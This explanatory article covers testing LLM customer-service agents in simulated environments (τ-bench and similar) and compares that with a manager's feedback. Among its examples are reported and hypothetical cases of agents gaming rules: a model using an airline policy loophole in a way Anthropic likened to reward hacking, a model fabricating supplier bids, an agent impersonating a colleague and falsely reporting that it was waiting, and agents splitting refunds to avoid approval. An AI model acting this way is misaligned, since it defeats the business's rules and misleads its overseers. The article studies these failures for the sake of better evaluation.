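# Testing LLM agents in simulation before release, compared with feedback from a human manager

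## What it means to test an agent before release

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. For example, it can look up an order, issue a refund, send an email or pass a case to a colleague. Companies give agents work such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and they need to know before release whether an agent will follow their rules. They test it on made-up cases in a simulated workplace, with simulated customers and no real money, and check what it did.

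A hypothetical online retailer wants an agent to handle its refund requests, about 10,000 conversations a month. The agent must follow four rules that a new employee could learn in a morning. It must verify the customer's identity before doing anything else, get a person's approval for any refund over 100 euros, refuse refunds after 30 days, and hand unclear cases to a person.

### Why the same request can lead to different actions

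*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works, using a support agent much like the retailer's. The software combines the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy, and the list of available tools into one long text. The model continues that text. The software reads the continuation as an action, such as a call to the order-lookup tool, and carries it out. It then adds the result from the order database to the text, and the loop starts again.

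Variation arises when the model continues the text. The model computes a score z for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses, and usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the support agent has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. If those made-up figures held for the first move in all the retailer's conversations, the agent would deny about 190 customers' requests a month before looking up their orders. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance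 of a denial to 0.1%, and raising it to 2 increases it to 7.9%.

An agent often varies its output for the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. One cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the make-up of a batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Another cause is caching, the reuse of computation from earlier requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports experiments in which every request was sent alone, which rules out batching, and the output repeated token for token only with the cache switched off. The agent's behaviour can also vary for reasons outside the model, because databases change and tools time out.

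Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Any variation over the 1,140 runs therefore came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87. The values the agents filled in, such as dates and search terms, were less similar, at 0.69, and at only 0.52 for deliberately vague requests. Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

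Yagubyan also scored the runs for correctness. On tasks where a model used nearly the same tools every time, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% on the other tasks. Differences in the filled-in values did not measurably reduce correctness, since many were as small as "Alice" versus "alice". This probably does not hold for refunds, where one of the values is the amount of money. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are old, but current agents still sample tokens the same way.

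### How an early error spreads

Each turn of the loop builds on the results of earlier turns, so one wrong step can lead to a wrong outcome even if the agent does everything else correctly. Suppose two orders are under the same surname and the refund agent opens the wrong one. It then reads the wrong purchase date, correctly calculates that 30 days have passed since then, and politely refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one.

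Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The figures rely on an LLM's annotations. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch an early error and finish the job properly.

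A list of fixed questions with model answers cannot expose errors of this kind, because the customer's next message depends on what the agent has just done. In the InfoQ podcast *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, Zhou Yu argues on these grounds for simulations that respond to the agent and vary the customer's personality and goals.

### The parts of a test

The vocabulary used here comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2026. The guide gives the example of an agent that books flights. Suppose a simulated customer wants a seat on the morning flight to Lisbon, the database holds two free seats, and the agent passes if a reservation in the customer's name exists at the end. The starting situation, the user with a goal, and the criteria for success together form a *scenario*, which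 Anthropic calls a "task". One run of the agent through the scenario is a *trial*. Because runs differ, testers repeat the same scenario several times. They use the results to calculate measures such as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials.

The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including the messages and the tool calls. In this trial, it ends with the agent telling the customer that the flight has been booked, even though the booking system returned an error. The *outcome* is the state of the records after the trial, and here the reservations table is empty. A *grader* is the code, model or person that scores the trial. This agent would pass if the grader read only the last message, but fail if the grader queried the database. A *suite* is a collection of scenarios that testers run together. For example, a customer support suite might cover refunds,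 cancellations and escalations.

An agent can also leave correct records while failing to follow the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file identical disputes over an unauthorised bank payment. Only one tells the customer that the bank requires written confirmation and where to send it, as required by regulation. Over 840 runs in banking, insurance and four other regulated fields, 69% reached the right outcome, but only 14% also followed the required process. The 14% partly reflects strict grading, since one failed check of any severity failed the whole process. Similarly, if the refund agent refunds the correct amount, 80 euros, without verifying the customer's identity, the refunds table looks correct and the missing check is visible only in the transcript.

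### Competent but unwanted

A *business requirement* is what the organisation wants the agent to do or never do, whether written down or known only to its staff. An agent is misaligned with a business requirement when it competently does something the business did not want. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides breaches of customer service policy into forbidden actions, such as granting a change to someone who is not eligible, and omitted steps, such as identification or confirmation. An agent can breach policy in either way while skilfully completing the customer's request. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) treats "business adherence" as something to measure separately, and criticises most earlier tests for looking at tool use or task completion instead.

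In τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service scenarios, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings. When a distressed passenger asks for such a change, the expected answer is a refusal. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented it as an insightful and legitimate solution.

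Anthropic was less enthusiastic in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. It described a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and reported that the model also achieved the same result by cancelling the booking and making a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". When testers reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, the behaviour stopped.

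The right description depends on what the airline wanted. It might have welcomed the extra fare from the upgrade, or it might have sold cheap tickets because their holders cannot change flights. The airline is invented, so it has no preference, and its written policy did not settle the question. The retailer does have a preference, but its rules have similar loopholes, which the agent can use in ways that leave customers happy. When a customer is owed 180 euros and the agent is limited to refunds of 100, it issues two refunds of 90. When another customer asks for a refund on day 34, after the 30-day period has ended, the agent exchanges the item for an identical one, which starts a new 30-day period, and then refunds the replacement.

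Sometimes pursuing its goal leads an agent to do things its owner would not accept. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a simulated year of running vending machines, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182, a success if judged only by profit, but fabricated supplier bids while doing so.

Lack of ability is a different problem, as when the agent has the right purchase date and the right rule but miscounts the days. A more capable model may fix that, but there is little reason to expect it to fix the split refund, which takes more skill than an honest request for approval. A more capable model may well find more such workarounds.

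An agent can also fail because it lacks information. If the retailer extends the return period over Christmas but announces it only in an email to staff, the agent will refuse a customer on day 40, as its instructions require. The fault then lies with whoever failed to pass on the email. Agents also hide such gaps by making up answers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots whose invented answers sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that leave the business to pay for the consequences.

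A test can show whether an agent failed because it lacked information or because it disobeyed instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses two support scenarios to do this. The first checks whether the agent can retrieve the current policy and carry out its first remedy. In the second, the customer declines an extension and demands a refund, and the test checks whether the agent offers a credit once before refunding, as the policy requires. A generic support agent might reasonably refund at once. The agent retrieved the policy in 29 of 30 trials of the paper's own system and in every trial of two alternative designs. If an agent retrieves the policy and still skips the credit, the problem is disobedience, and supplying the policy again won't fix it.

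### Two ways of correcting a worker

Suppose the retailer's staff write a scenario in which a verified customer wants 140 euros back after ten days. They run ten trials, and in two of them the agent pays without asking anyone. They change the refund tool so that it rejects any amount above 100 euros, then run the scenario again. The test involved no real customers, and because the limit is built into the tool, it applies to every later conversation.

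Suppose a new employee does the same thing in her first week. Her manager reads the case on Friday, tells her to ask next time, and explains that fraud mostly involves large refunds. She asks next time, and she may also become more careful about a suspicious refund of 95 euros, which nobody mentioned. The 140 euros are lost, but the manager could correct the mistake without having foreseen it. This is *manager feedback*, correction that a responsible person gives after seeing the work in order to change later work. A manager can give it to an agent too, but someone must then turn it into a changed instruction, a stored note or a new limit, because the model's learned parameters do not change while it is in use.

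Software engineers know both kinds of correction. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an inner loop, in which developers revise a program until it passes its tests, and an outer loop, in which people look at how the released program behaves and revise the requirements or the tests. They argue that the outer loop is necessary because of a "requirement gap" between what people want and what they write down. People can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the rule behind it. In one example that fits the retailer, a person may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. A test suite written the week before would have had no scenario for this, because nobody had yet realized they wanted the rule.

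Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that agents lack much of the business context that experienced employees take for granted. Lorica also says that a second agent reviewing the same incomplete requirements may miss what the first one missed. After a failure in real use, Lorica wants the team to find out whether the agent was defective, the requirements were incomplete or the tests assumed unrealistic conditions.

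Anthropic's guide describes teams without tests who wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke. An error in 1% of the retailer's conversations would reach 100 customers a month. Automated tests can cover thousands of scenarios before any customer is affected, but the same guide warns of false confidence when those scenarios do not match real use. The questions for the retailer are how many of the errors that a good manager would correct can be found before release, how many will come to light only when someone has seen the real work, and what each way of looking costs.

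## Turning business requirements into checks

A test can only find breaches of rules that someone has turned into checks, and few business rules start out in that form. The retailer has a returns policy on its website, a training document for new staff, and many unwritten habits. Before anyone builds a simulated shop, someone has to turn all this into statements that are either true or false of a finished conversation.

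### From a policy to single statements

Written policies are the easiest to collect. Past cases show what goes wrong. Anthropic recommends starting with the checks a team already runs by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue. It says that 20 to 50 simple scenarios drawn from real failures are a great start. The unwritten rules have to come from people. One way to learn them is to show an experienced employee a closed case and ask what would have changed her decision. At the retailer, she might mention that staff never take back opened cosmetics, or that they waive the 30-day limit when the courier lost the parcel.

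The next step is to split the material into single statements, because one verdict on a whole paragraph of policy doesn't show which part the agent broke. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a separate validator for each requirement. A model drafted either a short program or a step-by-step plan for checking the requirement. Every output was then judged by the program or by a second model following the plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of these judgements and agreed with 95.6% of them. The requirements applied to single outputs, which are easier to check than a long conversation.

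Under the requirement "refund up to 100 euros after verifying identity", the agent must verify identity first and must not pay more than 100 euros on its own authority. The requirement permits refunds but doesn't oblige the agent to make them, so an agent that verified every customer and refunded nobody would comply. The retailer therefore also needs to state that the agent must pay when a customer is entitled to a refund of up to 100 euros.

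Other requirements call for judgement, such as what to do about a lamp with a scratched base. A check can still list the acceptable outcomes. For example, the retailer might accept a partial refund or a handover to a person, but fail the agent for a flat refusal.

The statements then need ranking by how much harm a breach would do, starting with those about actions that change records. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline scenarios, each extra or missing action that changed a record cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. One such error would lower an 80% success rate to 14% for a record-changing action and to 76% for a lookup. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because τ-bench compares the final database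 with the expected one and lookups leave it unchanged.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights breaches by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so four mild breaches count as much as one severe breach. Those weights would not suit the retailer if a mild breach is forgetting a confirmation email and a severe one is giving a customer's address to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since an average can hide rare disasters. The retailer could write a rough cost in euros next to most statements and treat a few, such as the one about addresses, as conditions the agent must meet however good its other results are.

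Finally, each scenario needs a *reference solution*, a worked example that passes every grader. In the reference solution for a 140-euro refund, the agent verifies the customer, opens the order, asks for approval and pays once a person has agreed. According to Anthropic, a reference solution proves that the scenario is solvable and that the graders work. If a strong model fails 100 out of 100 trials, the fault is more likely to be in the scenario than in the model.

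### Three cases that the sentence does not settle

Suppose a verified customer returns two 60-euro orders in one conversation. Each refund is under the limit, but together they come to 120 euros. The sentence is unclear about what the limit applies to, so the agent may or may not need approval. If the limit applies to each refund separately, the agent can get around it by splitting a larger refund.

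| The limit applies to | Two orders of 60 euros, one conversation | One order of 180 euros, paid as 90 and 90 in one conversation | Two orders of 60 euros, in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Agent may pay | Agent may pay | Agent may pay |
| Each order | Agent may pay | Needs approval | Agent may pay |
| Each conversation | Needs approval | Needs approval | Agent may pay |
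| Each customer over 30 days | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |

The right row depends on what the limit is for. If the retailer wants to catch expensive mistakes on single purchases, a limit per order is enough. If it is worried about fraud, only the last row works, because a fraudster will soon learn to start a second conversation. That row also creates the most work. If 3% of the 10,000 monthly conversations bring the total of a customer's small refunds above 100 euros, staff have 300 more approvals a month, which take 20 hours at four minutes each.

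It is easy to choose a row by accident. An illustrative refund scenario in Anthropic's guide checks that the amount passed to the refund tool is at most 100. Read literally, this limits each payment, so an agent that pays 90 euros twice would pass.

Suppose a woman wants to return a coat that her brother gave her. She can prove who she is, but the identity check fails because the order is in his name. The retailer has to decide whose identity matters and what a gift recipient can show instead, perhaps the number on a gift receipt. It also has to decide who gets the money and whether the agent may tell her the price. A refund to the original card would go to her brother, who would then learn that she didn't want the coat, while a voucher would go to her.

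Date rules can also be ambiguous. Suppose a customer in New York asks for a refund at 8 p.m. on day 30, when it is already 2 a.m. on day 31 at the retailer's office in Berlin. She is within the 30-day limit only if the retailer goes by New York time. If nobody chooses a time zone, the result depends on the one the order database uses to store dates. The retailer also has to specify whether the day of purchase counts as day 0 or day 1, and whether the request or the parcel must arrive by the deadline.

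### Would two experts agree?

Anthropic considers a scenario good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether the agent passed. The experts should also be able to pass the scenario themselves, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The retailer can try this by having two experienced employees judge the same transcript separately. If they disagree about whether the refund to New York should pass, the retailer has found a decision it still needs to make before paying for any trials.

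Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested in *DRIP-R* what models do when nobody has made such decisions. They took Amazon's public returns policy, which accepts items in "unused condition" without defining it, and wrote 40 return cases that depend on unclear passages like this one. They paired each case with ten simulated customers, and four models handled all 400 combinations. All four models reached the same outcome, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal, in only 4.2% of the combinations, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Two human annotators who judged which outcomes were plausible in ten of the cases also disagreed substantially, so the models were not simply misreading a clear policy.

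A single model wasn't consistent either. When the researchers repeated a sample of the scenarios three times, pairs of runs by the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Anxious and outgoing customers also did slightly better than agreeable ones. When the researchers gave the agents an explicit rule for each ambiguity, the score for following policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. That is a modest gain, but the score measured whether the policy text could justify the agent's behaviour, not whether the agent reached the one outcome that a business wanted.

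The two-expert test has limits. Two people who trained under the same supervisor can share a habit that the owner would dislike. They may also agree because most transcripts are easy. If each person independently passed 90% of transcripts at random, they would agree on about 82% of them. The test is more informative with borderline cases like the coat.

### Sorting failures by who can repair them

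Once the statements exist, somebody must decide what it means when one is broken and who should act on it. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, a paper from Meta, Luo and Gao (2026) describe a scheme for evaluating agents that answer customers on behalf of many businesses. They judge each conversation as a whole, because some of the worst faults can't be seen in any single message. For example, an agent may ask for the order number twice, or promise a refund and later say that one isn't possible.

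The scheme assigns each conversation exactly one of seven end states, based on whether the agent completed every valid request and, if not, what prevented it. The examples and the last column below apply these states to the retailer.

| End state | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | The agent correctly refunds 60 euros | Nobody |
| Partial resolution | The agent refunds one item and hands an unclear case about another to a person | The person who takes over |
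| Invalid conversation handled well | Someone sends advertising and the agent closes the chat | Nobody |
| Unfinished conversation handled well | The agent asks for an order number and the customer leaves | Nobody |
| Model-capability gap only | The agent has the right dates but miscounts the days | The team that builds the agent |
| Knowledge-coverage gap only | The agent refuses a refund on day 40 because nobody gave it the Christmas extension | The returns department |
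| Both gaps | The agent lacks the Christmas extension and also skips the identity check | Both |

Luo and Gao separate the two gaps because an agent's operator can fix the agent but can only ask the business for missing facts. Suppose 600 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations end with only a model-capability gap, 400 with only a knowledge-coverage gap, and 200 with both. The model success rate is 1 − 800/10,000, or 92%, and the knowledge coverage rate is 1 − 600/10,000, or 94%. Even with a perfect model, the agent would lack information it needed in 600 conversations. If the two gaps were counted together, engineers would receive all 1,200 failed conversations, including the 400 that failed only because the business hadn't supplied the facts.

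Some cases are harder to assign. An agent that lacks a fact and makes one up has both gaps, since it could have admitted that it didn't know. In the New York case, there is no fact to supply because nobody at the retailer has decided which clock to use. It makes sense to send that case to the returns department too, because otherwise an engineer will settle it with a line in the agent's instructions and set returns policy without meaning to. Automated graders also struggle to tell the gaps apart, and in Meta's first audit they detected model-capability gaps no better than chance.

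### When the answer key is wrong

The seven end states leave out cases where the agent was right and the check was wrong. This happened often in τ-bench, which lists the expected actions for each scenario. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked every scenario by hand and published corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore discarded those 24 and used the remaining 26.

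Some of the expected answers broke the airline's policy. One required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a passenger with a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking. Others named the wrong passengers or charged for free bags. In several tasks, the answer key accepted only one order of steps when others were just as good. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks also mentions dates that had already passed, which made the requested action impossible.

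The instructions for the simulated customers were often incomplete as well. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. The benchmark accepts only one of them, so an agent can fail by guessing wrong. Two experts reviewing the scenario would have caught the ambiguity.

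These errors changed which model looked best. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking with 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 51.3%. On the corrected version, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking with 58.5%. The original differences were small enough to be noise, but a company that chose its model from those scores would have picked the wrong one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped airline scores at about 70%. Anthropic's results on the later τ²-bench, which inherited the tasks, fit this estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original tasks, but 87.8% and 77.4% after Anthropic made its own corrections.

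Wrong answer keys also distort judgements about an agent's confidence, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked better calibrated on the 26 clean tasks, meaning their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely.

### Was the airline loophole a success or a breach?

Anthropic's corrections included changes to how the benchmark handles policy loopholes, such as the one Claude Opus 4.5 used when it upgraded a basic economy ticket and then changed the flight. The model reasoned openly about this, calling upgrading first "a legitimate path within the policy" in the passage Anthropic published.

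This could reasonably be called a success, because the policy permitted both steps, the passenger paid the difference in fare, and nobody deceived anyone. Cuadron and colleagues seem to have read the policy the same way. In the accepted answers to one of their corrected scenarios, the agent upgrades a basic economy ticket before changing the flight, and in another scenario it cancels the booking and makes a new one.

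The argument for calling it a breach is that it defeated the rule's purpose. Anthropic's system card describes the result as an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent", and says that the behaviour seemed to come from empathy for distressed customers. A real airline might object to its agent making exceptions for customers who tell sad stories. Anthropic conceded that in other contexts such behaviour could count as reward hacking, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective while defeating its purpose.

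Under the policy as written, the model's answer was acceptable and the benchmark should not have required a refusal. Informed readers of the policy reached opposite verdicts, so the scenario fails the two-expert test. Such scenarios are a poor measure of whether an agent obeys policy. Anthropic similarly advises against using the original airline section to measure policy adherence. It had an interest in that conclusion because the corrections raised its model's score by almost 18 points, but Amazon's audit had also found many faults. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since adopted fixes from both.

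The retailer's split refund is a clearer breach than the upgrade. The upgrade uses a written permission, and the airline gets paid for it, while splitting the refund into two payments of 90 euros serves only to avoid the retailer's approval requirement. Still, the retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to distinguish these cases. Anthropic advises businesses to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. For the retailer, that means replacing "no refund above 100 euros without approval" with "no customer receives more than 100 euros in 30 days without approval, in any number of payments". The check should then add up each customer's payments in the refunds table over 30 days, however the agent issued them.

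### Reviewers who change their minds

Even a careful list of statements will change once people start reading transcripts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad while a tool proposed criteria and wrote checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept revising their criteria as they graded. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

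Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. Another, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study was small, used a single simple task and tested models that are now very old, but the difficulty it describes comes from the participants rather than the models.

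Later work on business agents is consistent with this. At Meta, when an automated grader and a human reviewer disagree, a more experienced reviewer decides the case. Luo and Gao report that the reviewer, the grader or the written guideline may be the cause, and that any of them may need changing. Even labels that experts had approved changed during these reviews.

Finer scales don't help much. When Borkakoty and colleagues had pairs of expert annotators rate conversations from 1 to 5, the two gave the same score only 23% of the time, and random scores would match 20% of the time. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that 72% of ratings were within one point of each other, but 52% of random scores would be that close. This is another reason to prefer single statements that are either true or false.

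The retailer can plan for such changes. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would take an employee at the retailer an afternoon. After that, the retailer needs to date each change to a statement and regrade the old transcripts against the new version. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate may only mean that the rule got looser. Both participants who changed "every" to "most" relaxed a rule to fit what the model already did. That may be sensible for names in tweets, but if a reviewer at the retailer starts to feel that most customers, rather than all, should go through an identity check, the reviewer should refer the change to whoever is responsible for fraud.

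## Building a test environment

The retailer's rule is that no customer may receive more than 100 euros in refunds in 30 days without approval. To check that the agent follows this rule, the retailer needs a table of refunds to add up, a tool that writes to the table, and a date from which to count back 30 days. A test environment provides all three without paying out real money.

### What the environment has to contain

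A test database should hold awkward records as well as tidy ones. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) filled a mock online shop with 500 customers, using a short program mostly written by GPT-4. The program drew names from lists of 30 first names and 30 surnames, including Muller without the umlaut. A missing accent can matter. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation then exposed a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The retailer's test data needs a Müller, two customers with the same surname, and an order that someone paid for partly with a voucher.

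The agent reads and changes these records through tools, and its permissions state what it may do with them. Tuan and Sanyal list permissions explicitly. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of report and escalate a case, but may not approve loans or execute trades. The retailer's agent may look up orders and issue refunds, but may not edit a purchase date. If the live system would let it edit the date anyway, the test system must do so too. Otherwise testers could not discover that the agent sometimes moves a purchase from day 34 to day 29 to please a customer.

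A live agent often has to find a rule before it can follow it. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank where the agent has to work from about 700 linked documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. If the retailer pastes its four rules into the agent's test instructions, but the live agent has to search a staff handbook for them, the test doesn't check whether the agent can find the rules.

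The environment also needs its own clock. The airline policy in τ-bench sets the current time to 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, because some answers depend on whether a passenger booked within the last 24 hours. If the retailer writes a scenario about an order from 1 March but uses the computer's real date, an agent that correctly pays the refund on 11 March will pass. By 5 April, 35 days after the order, the same agent will fail for correctly refusing, because the test still expects a refund. The retailer can freeze the clock or have a program set the order date to ten days before each run, as long as the tools and the agent's instructions use the same date.

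### Three ways to imitate a tool

A hand-written mock is a small program that stands in for the real tool. A programmer might need several days to write mocks of the retailer's few tools. After that, they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer to the same request. The typical error is to make a mock stricter or laxer than the live tool. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they don't check the baggage allowance, so the agent has to. If the retailer's mock rejects refunds above 100 euros and the live tool doesn't, an agent that tries to refund 140 euros will be blocked in testing but will overpay customers after release.

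A resettable copy of the real system applies the system's own rules, so it avoids many of these differences. A program restores a saved version of the database before every trial. Building such a copy takes more engineering. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, who had worked with a start-up. Its agent repairs computing infrastructure. The team hoped for a shortcut, but had to build a simulated cluster of machines, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents and make it rewindable. "Everybody is doing the hard thing," Buleandra said. Errors usually come from parts that the copy lacks, such as the courier's live tracking service, or from outdated data. The retailer would also have to remove its customers' personal details.

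The third option is to have a language model simulate the tool. Yao and colleagues mention ToolEmu, a 2023 project that does this to look for safety risks. This takes little work to set up, since a written description of each tool can be enough, but every tool call then requires a second model call. The model can also contradict itself. It might give an order's total as 80 euros and later as 85, so that a correct refund looks wrong. There are also no records to inspect at the end unless someone adds a real database.

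For refunds, it makes sense to run most trials on hand-written mocks and a smaller number on a copy of the real system before release. Sending the same requests to both would show where the mocks are wrong. Having a model imitate the tools is more useful for trying out an idea before anyone has built the real system.

### A τ-bench scenario from start to finish

In one scenario in the mock shop, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis, following an instruction that only it sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

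The agent receives a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change records. Under the policy, it must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and get an explicit "yes" before any change. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both a return and an exchange.

In one possible successful run, Davis makes her request, and the agent asks for her name and postcode. It finds her account, opens the order and looks up the cheaper beds and chairs. It tells her that returning the bottle would save her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64. She chooses the return and confirms it. The agent calls the return tool, an ordinary Python function, which changes the order's status. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop marker.

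A program then calculates the score as r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each factor is otherwise 0, so the agent passes only if both are 1. The agent's wording and any extra lookups don't affect the score.

The comparison only works if each scenario has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each draft, read the transcript and revised the customer's instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail scenario more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. The airline scenarios still contained errors. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison passes an agent that returns the bottle without waiting for a "yes".

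They also tried removing the policy document. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline scenarios, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop. Most of its successes in the shop didn't depend on reading the rules, because the rules were close to common sense. The retailer can repeat this experiment with its returns policy. If its agent passes nearly as often without the policy, the suite barely tests whether the agent follows it. The suite then needs more scenarios with rules that nobody would guess, such as the one about opened cosmetics.

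In 2024, a retail conversation cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. At those prices, running 50 scenarios ten times each would cost the retailer about $305.

### When the customer can act too

In τ-bench the simulated customer can only talk, but someone calling about a broken phone connection also has to press buttons. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company where the simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of a mock phone. It treats the situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which several players act on a shared state and each sees only part of it. The agent sees the customer's account and can switch on roaming, while the customer sees the phone and can switch off airplane mode. They take turns, and at the end a program checks the state of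 the account and the phone, for example whether the phone has a connection.

Each problem in this environment consists of a function that causes it (such as one that turns on airplane mode), the tool call that solves it, and a check that the solution worked. A program combined problems from 15 groups into 2,285 scenarios, and Barres and colleagues chose 114 of them. The program also verified that each scenario was solvable and that it remained unsolved until every step of the solution was complete.

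Barres and colleagues also let agents operate the phone themselves, to measure how much harder it is to guide a customer. Success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the agents had to guide the customer. The problems were the same, so the drop came from communication and coordination. Those agents used models from early 2025, and the drop may be smaller with newer ones. Giving the customer a phone also made the simulation more reliable, since the customer could check the phone's state instead of making it up.

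The retailer's customers can also act on shared systems. A customer might ask for an 80-euro refund and, while the agent looks up the order, ask her bank to reverse the card payment. She may then receive 160 euros. To test this, the retailer would have to give the simulated customer a tool for disputing a payment.

### Later versions and current scores

Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026, adding spoken conversations and the simulated bank. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the bank scenarios. When agents received exactly the documents they needed, success rose only to 40%, so much of the difficulty lay in understanding and applying the rules. The best score has since roughly doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

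Agents do better when the policy is short and the customer types rather than speaks. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best text models score about 85% on the older kind of scenario. Voice agents' scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. When voice agents fail, it is often because they misheard a name or email address and cannot identify the caller.

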